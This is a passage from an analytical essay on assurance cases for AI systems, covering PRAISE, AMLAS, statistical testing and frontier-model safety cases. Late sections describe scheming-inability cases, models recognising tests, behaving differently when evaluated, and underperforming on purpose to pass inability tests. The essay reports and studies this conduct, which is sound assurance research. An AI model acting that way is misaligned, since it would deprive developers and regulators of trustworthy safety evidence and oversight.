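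The hospital's simpler triage model satisfied three separate cases but missed 44 more seriously ill patients. In a PRAISE case, the team would have to weigh those missed patients against the value of clearer explanations and justify the trade-off to the people it would harm. The team could still choose badly, but a reviewer would have a written claim to dispute, which the separate cases did not provide.

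In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) support this case by imagining a diagnostic system that works perfectly, is worth its cost, explains itself and shows no bias. They ask whether a health service should therefore adopt it widely. They think these findings together are not enough to justify deployment, because a system that influences or makes decisions changes how care works. A defender of separate arguments could answer that the list was incomplete and add an argument about changes to care. The residents' complaint is harder to answer this way, because it concerns how the results of the other arguments combine.

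### Use that people could not reasonably reject

Porter and colleagues consider the use of a system acceptable if "affected stakeholders could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". The idea comes from social contract theory, especially the work of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who asks which principles people could justify to one another. Anyone can object to anything, so a protest does not by itself show that a use is unacceptable. A taxi firm that opposes driverless rivals only to protect its profits is not rejecting them reasonably in Scanlon's sense, because it is not looking for terms that others seeking agreement could accept. Residents may also have good grounds to object even if they never complain.

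Everyone affected has equal moral standing, so a large total benefit is not enough to make a project ethically acceptable if a small group bears the harm. The goal claim is about use because that covers both misuse of a well-designed system and unethical development, which careful use cannot make up for.

### Tables of benefit, harm and autonomy

PRAISE adapts four principles from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not causing unjustified harm), respect for human autonomy, and justice. A team makes its arguments about benefit, harm and autonomy first and records the results for each affected group in a table.

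For every benefit, the team states what kind it is, how likely it is and how much it matters to the group that receives it, and then monitors whether it lasts. Porter and colleagues require developers to show that a system does some good, which regulators seldom ask for. They quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

The argument about harm follows the same steps, with severity in place of importance, and its table lists the risks that remain after the team has done what it can to control them. The argument covers harms that a typical safety case does not, including psychological harm, invasions of privacy, lost work and environmental damage. It also covers discrimination, which Porter and colleagues regard mainly as an injustice but find more practical to address alongside other hazards.

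The autonomy table covers only people in close contact with the system. The team asks whether the system manipulates or deceives these people, whether it responds to the considerations they would want it to, whether they can give informed consent, and whether they can physically stop it.

Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary robo-taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to destinations within an area five miles wide. The table below combines their examples and fills a few gaps.

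| Group | Benefits | Remaining risks | Constraints on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and cheaper travel | Collisions, stress, cameras that record them | The taxi may stop for a drunken party that a lone passenger at night would refuse to ride with |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Collisions, stress, loss of privacy, worse detection of some groups | They may have to change their daily habits, or be unable to stop a faulty taxi |
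| Taxi drivers | None | Loss of work | They share the road with vehicles they never agreed to |
| Workers who build and run the taxis | Pay | Exploitation in the supply chain | Depends on their working conditions |
| Manufacturer and operator | Profit | Lawsuits, financial losses, damaged reputation | Not assessed |
| City council | Greater efficiency, lower costs | Public blame if the service fails | Not assessed |

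### The justice argument

The justice argument sits directly below the goal claim. Its claim is that the benefits, tolerable remaining risks and tolerable constraints on autonomy are distributed equitably, allowing for the disadvantages that some groups already have.

The team first looks for unacceptable combinations of roles, a method that Porter and colleagues take from Hansson. No group may bear risk without benefit, or for a minimal benefit without compensation, and nobody at risk may have their autonomy unduly constrained. The taxi drivers' combination is unacceptable because their row has a risk and no benefit. The city would have to offer them something, such as retraining or other work. Pedestrians might also need more than a slight improvement in road safety. If the team cannot remove an unacceptable combination, Porter and colleagues assume that the service should not go ahead.

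Next, the team checks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities. Disabled passengers may find the taxis hard to use, and poorer residents may have to travel further to find affordable transport.

In the last step, the project team and the affected groups, or representatives they trust, try to reach what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. They move back and forth between their intuitions about the service, wider ethical principles, and the technical, legal and financial facts, changing the plans as they go. They stop when everyone can endorse the result without further changes or an unpalatable compromise. In the robo-taxi example, residents might agree on condition that the council publishes air quality data and reconsiders the service if the air falls below an agreed standard, and that the operator guarantees passengers' privacy.

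Rawls proposed that people deliberate as if they did not know their own place in society. Porter and colleagues doubt that real participants can do this, and instead ask them to pursue an outcome acceptable to everyone. They recommend that an independent person, such as an ethicist, keep the discussion focused on that aim. They warn that the strongest interests could otherwise dominate the discussion.

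Transparency has a supporting role throughout. Porter and colleagues draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, and want information about the system's workings and the decisions behind it to be sufficient, true, relevant and clear. If the taxis repeatedly fail to give way at certain junctions, for example, investigators need to know why the developer included or altered particular training data. Transparency is not a core principle because it can do harm. Too much information can distract readers from a developer's bad intentions, and openness can weaken security.

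Explanations are therefore still a means to other ends. Burr and Leslie made this complaint about safety cases, but it has less force here because one of those ends is informed consent. The patient who wants to know why she is waiting could appeal to the autonomy argument even if an explanation would not make her safer.

### Where evidence stops

Judgements about values enter a PRAISE case well before the final discussion.

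| Step | What evidence can support | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | How far fares fall and air quality improves | How much each benefit should count |
| Harm | How often taxis collide, and how well they detect different pedestrians | How much remaining risk is tolerable |
| Autonomy | Whether passengers understand the terms and bystanders can stop a taxi in time | When a constraint is "undue" |
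| Roles | Which groups gain and which bear risk | What counts as a minimal benefit or fair compensation |
| Existing inequalities | Who can use the service, and what happens to cheaper transport | Which disadvantages the operator should offset |
| Final agreement | Who took part, what they accepted and what changed | Whether any remaining objection is reasonable |

Much of the right-hand column is decided in a value assessment, before anyone writes an assurance case. In a PRAISE case, the hospital's limit of five percentage points would itself be one of the claims, and a patient's objection that it was too high would be a defeater. This would benefit people who were absent when the team set its goals.

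The drawback of a single argument is that its conclusion mixes measurements with judgements. Excellent collision data could make readers more confident in the whole case, including the parts that no data can support. A careful team would mark which claims rest on tests and which on agreement, and say who agreed.

### The Dora study

Kaas and colleagues were the first to try to build a PRAISE case for a real system, Dora, made by the company Ufonia. Dora is an automated voice that telephones patients, for example after cataract surgery, and decides who needs to speak to a clinician. Twelve NHS trusts had commissioned it by 2023. In one comparison with an ophthalmologist who did not know Dora's recommendations, it caught 94% of the patients who needed attention (its sensitivity) and cleared 86% of the others (its specificity). In routine use, 445 of the 742 patients who completed a call (60%)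 no longer needed an appointment.

Researchers from York and staff from Ufonia worked through the pattern in four workshops. The benefits to patients were well supported. In a survey, 170 patients with an average age of 76 gave a median score of nine out of ten when asked whether they would recommend Dora. The benefits to clinicians were much less certain. Dora could free them from repetitive calls, but if it handled all the easy cases, they might see only the difficult ones and burn out sooner. Trainees would also lose practice at routine conversations.

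The autonomy argument revealed a further problem for clinicians. A hospital adopts Dora as an organisation, so individual clinicians have little opportunity to refuse it, and they have less power to intervene once Dora has its list of patients. Giving them control over every call would defeat the purpose of a system that can ring 80 people at once. Kaas and colleagues worry that frontline clinicians could become a "moral crumple zone", people who take the blame for a system they barely control. PRAISE has no principle of responsibility, which Porter and colleagues left for a separate argument, but responsibility was among the most serious issues raised in the workshops.

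Some patients may also lose out, including those who speak little English, have complex needs or are uncomfortable on the telephone. In one cataract service, though, the average wait for follow-up fell from six weeks to a target of three to four after Dora was introduced, so patients who could not use it may still have benefited from the clinicians' extra time. The participants suggested offering a human caller, giving patients a number to ring with concerns, and having hospitals clarify who is responsible when something goes wrong.

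The participants found no clearly unacceptable combination of roles, but this finding depended on the assumption that the constraints on autonomy were not "undue", a question they had left open. They had no common scale for comparing a patient's health with a clinician's professional skills, and they did not consider environmental damage. Patient representatives, frontline clinicians, managers and regulators had yet to join the discussion. The results were interim and did not establish the goal claim.

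The study is decent evidence that the pattern prompts useful questions, since a developer has little incentive to look for harm to the clinicians whose employers buy its product. It cannot show that PRAISE does this better than other methods, because the participants included the pattern's creators and the system's developer, and no second group assessed Dora in another way. An ordinary value assessment might have found the same problems. The University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)*, a guidance page, presents the study as an evaluation of the framework and suggests that PRAISE could point to a "gold standard" for ethics assurance, but four interim workshops are weak evidence for that.

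### PRAISE above the safety arguments

Habli and colleagues have since put PRAISE at the top of a larger structure, the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. This ethics argument rests on one or more arguments about the safety of whole systems, which cover the surroundings, the people involved and safeguards such as backup components. Each system argument rests on arguments about the AI models inside the system. The team uses AMLAS, a York method for assuring machine learning components, for models with a specific purpose. For a general-purpose model, the team argues either that the model lacks a dangerous capability or that controls reduce the risk.

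This makes safety one part of an argument about ethics, reversing the arrangement that Burr and Leslie criticised. The layers are also meant to let a reader trace a technical result up to a decision about people.

Habli and colleagues describe a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can harm patients. The original model would have made such changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. After the developers retrained the model to avoid them, its rate fell to 8%. This is good evidence that the model improved in a way that bears directly on patient safety. Whether 8% is acceptable when the clinicians' rate was 3% depends on what benefits the model offers in return and who receives them, which is a question for the justice argument.

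In the BIG structure, all the arguments beneath the ethics argument are about safety, and none is devoted to benefit or autonomy. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. They point to one candidate, a procedure for writing rules from social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. As an example, they apply it to a robot that helps people dress at home and also controls the curtains, where privacy and safety can easily conflict. They say case studies of real AI systems are urgently needed.

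### Can anyone measure a reasonable rejection?

Porter and colleagues concede that measurement is their pattern's main practical limitation. They have no settled way to measure non-financial benefits, non-physical harms or constraints on autonomy, and no thresholds for what is tolerable. They reply that a team can record its uncertainty in the tables and consider it in the final discussion. Recording uncertainty is honest, but it does not help a reviewer decide whether the goal claim is false. Agreement among the participants is weak support for the claim, because people also agree when they are tired, badly informed or outnumbered. Disagreement is hard to interpret too, since a lone dissenter may be selfish or may be right.

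The standard works better for ruling systems out. If taxi drivers lose their living and receive nothing, hardly anyone would call their objection unreasonable, even without a scale to measure it. PRAISE can therefore give firmer grounds for rejecting a system than for approving one, although its purpose is to justify approval.

A developer could also pass the test that no group bears only risk by choosing who counts as affected. The robo-taxi service, for example, would pass if its developer left the taxi drivers' row out of the table. Porter and colleagues expect teams to identify the groups together with the people concerned, and they want the most vulnerable to be adequately represented. They also ask how far the list should extend, for example to the miners who extract the minerals, the workers who label training images or future generations, and they warn that a narrow scope can become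 "wilful myopia". This advice is sound, but it fails as a safeguard because a developer can ignore it and still complete every step. The tables do make an omission easier for outsiders to spot, if outsiders see them.

### Munn's objection to principles

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, attacks the foundation of the approach by arguing that ethical principles for AI are meaningless, isolated and toothless. He calls them meaningless because terms such as "beneficence" and "justice" are so open to interpretation that a company can define them to suit its existing products and business goals. For example, one declaration promises to promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, while the computing behind AI adds to carbon emissions that harm many of them.

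AI principles are isolated because the companies where engineers work and the courses where they train largely ignore them. Munn cites an experiment by McNamara and colleagues in which telling software developers to consider their profession's code of ethics made no discernible difference to their decisions. The principles are also toothless because nobody enforces them. The advisory council that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI work could not veto projects.

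Porter and colleagues answer that PRAISE defines its terms, allows for weighing principles against each other, and leaves room for the detailed work on data and audits that Munn prefers. They add that companies will find ethics harder to ignore as principles enter regulation. Their confidence seems to have fallen slightly during revision. In the 2022 preprint, *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues claimed "some immunity" to Munn's criticisms, but the published version says only that the criticisms "need not come to pass".

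The reply on vagueness partly succeeds. A claim that taxi drivers will receive retraining is specific enough to check, whereas "justice" means little in a corporate declaration. Leaving some terms open is also useful, since fairness metrics can conflict and no single choice suits every setting. But much of the vagueness has moved into the words "undue", "unjustified" and "tolerable", and four workshops on Dora did not settle what "undue" meant for a clinician. A developer who writes its own case can still define these words to its advantage, although it now has to do so in writing.

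The Dora study is a small counterexample to the claim about isolation, because the developer's own staff spent four workshops on the principles and identified changes to propose. The study does not report whether Ufonia or any hospital made them.

The criticism of toothlessness still applies, because an argument pattern cannot compel a company to write a case, publish it or act on an unwelcome result. Porter and colleagues answer the criticism with a prediction about regulation. Munn wants any demand for accountability to be backed by lawsuits, fines and bans. A regulator could attach such penalties to a PRAISE case, but it would first have to decide what counts as failing one.

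## The case for assuring only measurable properties

A regulator that wanted to penalise a failed PRAISE case would struggle to define failure. Claims about a pedestrian detector are easier to judge. Suppose a carmaker claims that its detector detects at least 93% of the people in a defined area ahead of the car. If a fair test on a large set of images gives 85%, the claim is false, regardless of who wrote it or how carefully they worked.

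The engineering view of assurance is that a claim earns confidence by passing a test it could have failed, so an assurance case should contain only claims narrow enough for a test to refute. The claim "Nobody could reasonably reject this car" is compatible with almost any result, because its author can reinterpret "reasonably" after seeing the results. Narrow claims are also useful between people who don't trust each other, since a competitor or regulator can rerun the test. They also make it harder to present effort as achievement. Fairness and autonomy still matter on this view, but people should argue about them openly as values, without claiming that test data settles the question.

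Few people hold that only measurable properties should be assured. The strongest example of this view is a method from University of York researchers, but their BIG argument also puts an ethics argument above their safety arguments. The method can still be judged on its own.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work on a machine learning component into six stages. At each stage, the team produces evidence and fills in an argument pattern. The guidance is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before anyone uses them.

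| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component meets the safety requirements assigned to it, in a defined environment. | Requirements from the hazard analysis of the whole system; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component |
| 2. Requirements | The model satisfies those requirements, which the team has translated into measurable ones without losing their intent. | Expert reviews or simulations of the translated requirements |
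| 3. Data | The data for building and testing the model are sufficient. | Checks of the data against written criteria; a log of how the team collected and altered them |
| 4. Learning | The team developed the model in a sufficient way. | Internal test results; a log of design choices |
| 5. Verification | The finished model meets each measurable requirement. | Independent tests on data that the developers have not seen, mathematical proofs, or both |
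| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the system and during use. | Tests of the whole system in realistic scenarios; a log of predicted errors and the system's responses |

Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The safety requirement from stage 1 is that the detector identifies pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position when the car is 50 metres away. The requirement would be the same whatever technology the detector used. It also depends on the rest of the car, because a backup sensor or an attentive driver reduces how much the detector has to achieve. The argument assumes that the requirement is right, and support for that assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole car.

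In stage 2, the team turns "correct position" into requirements that a program can score. For example, the box the detector draws around a pedestrian can be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. Another requirement sets a minimum accuracy of 0.93 for detecting pedestrians, and others require the same performance in different light and for people in any pose. These requirements can miss part of the original meaning, so experts review them, or the team simulates a car whose detector meets them exactly and checks whether it drives safely.

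The data need to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. To judge completeness for a system that reads road signs, a team might consider 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, then list which of the 16,856 combinations are missing from its data. Hawkins and colleagues warn about imbalance with the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients.

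The team splits the data into three sets. Developers build the model with the first and test candidate models on the second during stage 4. They never see the third, which independent testers use in stage 5 to try to break the model. This set should include rare combinations, such as fog, ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road. If developers knew these cases, they could fix the individual failures and leave the general weakness in place.

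Mathematical proof can replace or supplement some tests, but it can be too narrow to be useful. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a proof might guarantee the classification of one image as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.06. A carmaker would learn very little from this about how the system classifies images in rain.

After stage 6, the car has to monitor the assumptions behind the tests. If the team tested the detector only in daylight, the car should measure the light and hand control to the driver when it gets dark. The team repeats the deployment process for every update.

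Engineers have shown that they can carry this out. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a worked safety case for an emergency braking system and counts 34 pieces of evidence produced by the AMLAS process. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025), in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, report applications in healthcare, cars and aerospace. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends the method to models that learn by trial and error. None of this is evidence that systems with an AMLAS case cause fewer accidents than systems without one.

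### From a test score to a hazard

Hawkins and colleagues note that a model's performance does not generally measure risk directly. A car's accuracy score falls by the same amount whether it misreads a 40 mph sign as 30 mph or as 70 mph, although the first mistake will annoy the driver behind and the second may kill someone.

A hazard analysis of the whole system is needed to establish what a detection rate means for safety. Engineers start with a harm, such as a collision with a pedestrian, and ask what the car would have to do to cause it. They then ask which detector failures could lead to that behaviour, which other parts of the car might prevent it, and how often the remaining failures may occur.

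The harm caused by a triage tool's errors can depend heavily on where it is used. In the test, the hospital's tool wrongly ranked 116 of the 1,600 seriously ill patients as low-risk. If nurses there regularly re-examine everyone in the waiting room and catch nine in ten of these patients in time, about 12 would remain in danger. If a hospital with fewer nurses caught only half, 58 would remain in danger. The model and its test score are the same at both hospitals, so further tests of the model could not reveal this difference.

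A good system can also compensate for a mediocre model. In another of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a car decides whether a pedestrian is present by taking the majority result from several camera frames. If the detector is right on 80% of frames and its errors are independent, a majority of five frames will be right about 94% of the time. But consecutive frames show the same person in the same dark coat, so the errors will often occur together and the gain will be smaller.

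York has since published matching whole-system guidance called SACE, which has eight stages, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*.

### How many trials a failure rate needs

Suppose a carmaker wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that its emergency braking fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the brakes would pass a single trial with probability 0.999 and pass *n* independent trials in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ. The carmaker needs enough trials to make a clean run unlikely for a system this bad:

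0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

It therefore needs 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 4,740 if the test plan, fixed in advance, allows one failure. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test less than one time in twenty, not that this particular system has a 95% chance of being safe enough.

Stricter claims quickly require more testing. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, report that the target for the most demanding level in conventional safety standards is between 1 failure in 10,000 demands and 1 in 100,000. A manufacturer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, and about 300,000 to show a rate below 1 in 100,000. Adler and Klaes estimate that models for common classification tasks in 2022 had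 error rates between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. They add that the standards apply these numerical targets only to random hardware faults and set no equivalent for software, so even conventional software engineers rarely had to prove such a figure.

The calculation holds only if the trials represent actual use. If the carmaker runs all 2,995 trials by day, when the brakes fail once in 10,000 encounters, it has about a 74% chance of seeing no failures. But if a fifth of real encounters happen at night, when the brakes fail once in 100, the overall failure rate is about 2 in 1,000, twice the limit.

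The trials also have to be independent. If the 2,995 trials are frames from 100 video clips, and the frames in each clip succeed or fail together, the carmaker has only 100 independent trials. If none of them fail, the carmaker can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%, which is 30 times the claimed limit.

Repeated attempts can produce a clean run by chance. A carmaker that tests 20 versions of its brakes, all exactly at the limit, has about a 64% chance that at least one gets a clean run. If it reports only that run, the 95% confidence figure is meaningless, so a reviewer also needs to know about the versions that failed.

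Finally, the result applies only to the version tested. After a change, the carmaker either repeats the trials or argues separately that the change could not affect braking. That may be easy to argue for a new dashboard colour, but it is hard for a retrained neural network, because training on night scenes can also alter how the model behaves by day. A company that rents its model from a supplier may not know that the model has changed.

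### Agreement without a right answer

Everyone can agree that a car hit a pedestrian, but many AI systems do work that has no agreed answer to compare with. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (January 2026), Lee, Zhu and colleagues, most of them at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, try to make such systems testable. They provide templates for claims, arguments and evidence, based on a review of 112 studies. They found that safety cases often include the claim that a system is no worse than a baseline but omit how well the baseline itself has been assured. At most a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring during use.

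Lee and colleagues offer four argument patterns. One is for risks that developers discover only through testing, one for systems that keep changing, and one for decisions that depend on numerical thresholds. The fourth, for work without a known right answer, replaces the claim "this system is safe" with "this system is at least as safe as what we use now".

They apply that pattern to a pilot system for government tenders. Two officials normally score each supplier's bid independently and then resolve their differences. The pilot replaces one official with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which receives the bid and the scoring criteria. The team did not train the model on past decisions because that would have inflated its agreement with the officials.

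The team created 200 synthetic tender cases and had both human pairs and human-AI pairs assess them. Inconsistency between reviewers averaged 3.0% for the human pairs and 2.8% for the human-AI pairs. Lee and colleagues had set an acceptance limit of 5%, and they conclude that the government can safely adopt the system.

The statistics support less than this. Lee and colleagues define the added risk as the difference between the pairs, which is −0.2 percentage points, and their general pattern compares that difference with a margin. In the example, however, they compare the new pair's rate of 2.8% with the 5% limit. That limit lets the new pair be inconsistent up to 5% of the time, whereas a five-point margin on the difference would allow up to 8%, well over twice the human rate. Meeting either threshold would not establish that the new pair is at least as consistent as the old one. If the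 percentages are shares of cases, the measured difference is less than half a case in 200, and chance alone could move it by about three points in either direction.

The goal claim, that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one, also covers much more than consistency. The team measured fairness and the quality of the justifications too, but gives figures only for inconsistency.

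Even a large, well-run trial of agreement could not show that the scores were right, though it could usefully show that replacing one official would not create more disputes to resolve. If officials tend to undervalue bids from small firms, an AI that does the same will agree with them, and an AI that doesn't will look inconsistent. Agreement can even be a bad sign here, because a second reviewer is meant to catch the first one's mistakes, and a reviewer that makes the same mistakes will score well on agreement without catching any.

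The team could create some test cases with known right answers. It could plant defects in the synthetic bids, such as a missing certificate or a total that does not add up, and count how many each pair finds. It could also submit the same bid under the names of a large and a small firm. These tests would cover only part of the job, but either could refute a claim about it.

### Safety cases for frontier models

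A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. It is not limited to one specific situation, such as approaching a particular crossing, so developers and researchers have mostly argued from what it can do. They usually make an inability argument, whose goal claim is that the model cannot cause some severe harm. The evidence comes from capability evaluations, which test relevant skills such as breaking into computer networks. Inability arguments suit the engineering view because a single success by the model is enough to refute the claim.

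This argument weakens as models become more capable. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in 2024 that capability evaluations were enough for the models of that time, but that much more capable models might need different arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) made the same prediction. Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer has to argue that nobody, including the model, will use it to cause unacceptable harm, which is harder to test than a claim that the model lacks the ability. A developer can hire a red team, a group that tries to defeat the safeguards, but the team's failure is good evidence only if its members were skilled and had a reason to try hard.

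Google DeepMind published a detailed inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. It addressed the risk that the model might covertly pursue goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and enough situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

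*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of this argument by six outside reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They easily found examples of severe harm that needed no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Nobody was hiding anything in either case, and a model with access to a similar system might not need to either. Even if DeepMind's tests had been perfect, the goal claim would still have depended on a premise about how harm happens, which no test of the model addressed.

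Habli and colleagues had already criticised frontier safety cases on these grounds, arguing that they examine a model's capabilities "in isolation of a specific deployment environment". They give the example of a model that could help a non-expert develop a biological weapon. Harm requires a person with hostile intentions and the necessary resources, and a service that gives this person access. Each offers a place to intervene that an analysis of the model alone will miss.

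A developer could answer that nobody can analyse every deployment of a general-purpose model, and that a real inability would hold in all of them. This is a good answer if the model still lacks the ability when it is connected to the rest of the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reworks DeepMind's argument, lists a serious defeater that remains open: tools, memory and accumulated context might give a model stealth that it lacked in the tests. The developer therefore still has to describe the deployment. The reworked case relies mainly on controls and other safeguards, and the paper suggests there is a strong case for dropping the inability branch.

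In a separate criticism from York, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that frontier safety cases mostly justify releasing a model that already exists. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that test flights are only one part of the safety argument. An AI developer working this way would identify hazards before training and might change the training to limit the model's knowledge of dangerous weapons. The safety case would then continue through monitoring until the developer retired the model.

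Current practice falls well short of this. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, but the outside reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used its case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. DeepMind published no hazard analysis with the case and did not say whether "the model" included tools, memory and safeguards. The case covered "internal deployment", which might mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. By the standards of AMLAS, the case had not completed stage 1. The reviewers nevertheless found it unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying frontier models, and they praised DeepMind for releasing its tests.

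### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a pedestrian detector on a test track, a language model may well recognize that it is being tested. This threatens the assumption that trials represent actual use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model to say which were which. They scored the answers using AUROC. A score of 0.8 means that, given one random record of each kind, the model rates the test as more test-like about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

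The study is strong evidence that the models have this ability, but they were asked directly, so the scores do not show how often they would make this judgement unprompted or act on it. Differences in format may also explain some of the scores, since the evaluation records were more often short questions and answers and the real ones were more often coding sessions.

In other experiments, described in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), changing a model's awareness of a test altered its safety-related behaviour, although the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Models that learned about evaluations during training may also behave more safely in one without mentioning that they have noticed it. A developer who searches the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests would then find nothing wrong. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One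 Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognising a test and behaving differently because of it as separate questions. It warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

This is the daylight problem again for the failure-rate calculation, but the tester may not be able to detect it. If a model recognises all 2,995 trials as tests and behaves well because of it, the clean run measures only its behaviour under test, and another 10,000 recognisable trials would not help. Inability arguments face a similar difficulty, because a model that fails a dangerous task may have underperformed on purpose.

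Test recognition weakens some results more than others. A model that breaks into a test network can break into networks, even if it recognised the test, so its success still refutes a claim that it lacks the ability. Tests that find no problem become much weaker evidence, and a safety case depends on them. Developers can limit this loss by measuring how recognisable each test is, which Li and colleagues' software allows, by building tests from real use, and by continuing to check behaviour after release, but the results still won't support a safety claim as simply as a crash test does.

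### What the narrow view leaves out

Even perfect tests would leave out much that people care about. Testing a robo-taxi's brakes cannot show whether taxi drivers should lose their jobs, and measuring Dora's accuracy does not settle how much control clinicians should keep. If an assurance case contains only measurable claims, a busy buyer may read a flawless case as approval of the whole project. Teams may also come to focus on whatever is easiest to measure. Hawkins and colleagues themselves warn that relying too much on a single measure is likely to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways.

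Defenders of the engineering view can reply that leaving a question out of an assurance case does not settle it. If the developer states the case's limits, the buyer can see what remains to be decided, and by whom. Adding a claim that no evidence could refute would not help the taxi drivers, but it would let the developer praise itself more. The boundary of what can be measured can also move, as it did when the hospital's explainability case included a measure of patients' understanding.

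This reply works for evidence but not for the limits engineers judge it against. Those limits, such as the hospital's five percentage points, still come from a value assessment.

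## The case for fixed requirements and independent audit

The approaches described so far differ over what an assurance case should claim, but they mostly leave the writing to the developer or the organisation that wants to use the system. Critics consider this the main flaw, because a team that sets out to argue that its triage tool is acceptable will look for reasons to think so and usually find some. The critics would rather have outsiders decide in advance what the tool must do, and an auditor with no stake in the result test whether it does.

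A convincing assurance case should reassure a regulator less if developers can often write one for an unsafe system too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If developers can write a convincing case for 95% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones, reading such a case should raise the regulator's confidence that the system is safe from 50% to only about 54%. If 95% of safe systems but only 10% of unsafe ones pass an outside test, a pass should raise that confidence to about 90%. Nobody knows the real figures, but the critics suspect that unsafe systems get convincing cases far too often.

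### Leveson's argument

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. She advised the US presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were recommending safety cases as the remedy. She read what she could find about them and argued against them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She later summarised her reasons in *NYTimes* (2014), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers.

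Her main reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. This bias can easily affect a team following Kelly's six steps, because none of them requires looking for evidence that the goal claim is false.

Honest checks can also introduce bias. When the hospital's test showed a one-point gap between patients from the poorest districts and everyone else, the team had the result it needed and could stop checking. If the gap had been eight points, somebody would probably have checked the records for mistakes, and might have found enough to bring the gap under five. Each correction could be justified, but correcting only unwelcome results will skew the findings towards what the team wants.

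Leveson adds that reviewers have the same bias as authors, and that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias. If so, giving the document to a different author will help less than one might hope.

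Leveson also objects that a developer who may choose any form of argument can choose one that the regulator doesn't understand. She describes a European regulator who told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to follow, so they accepted the applicants' probability calculations instead. When she asked how they could tell whether the calculations were even reasonable, he had no answer.

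Reviewing arguments properly also takes many people. By Leveson's count, Norway had about 100 specialists, all with postgraduate training or the equivalent, overseeing 105 offshore installations, and Britain had roughly one inspector per rig. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. She concluded that a safety case regime there would decay into no real oversight, and that prescriptive rules based on past accidents would need fewer staff.

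Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil and gas for the British government in the 1990s, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts Leveson's point about confirmation bias and says it is why the British and Australian offshore regimes rely so heavily on a regulator who challenges each case. This is a good answer for an industry with one specialist per installation, but few AI systems have a regulator of that kind. Leveson's staffing figures are therefore perhaps a bigger problem for AI safety cases than her point about confirmation bias.

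### The Nimrod safety case

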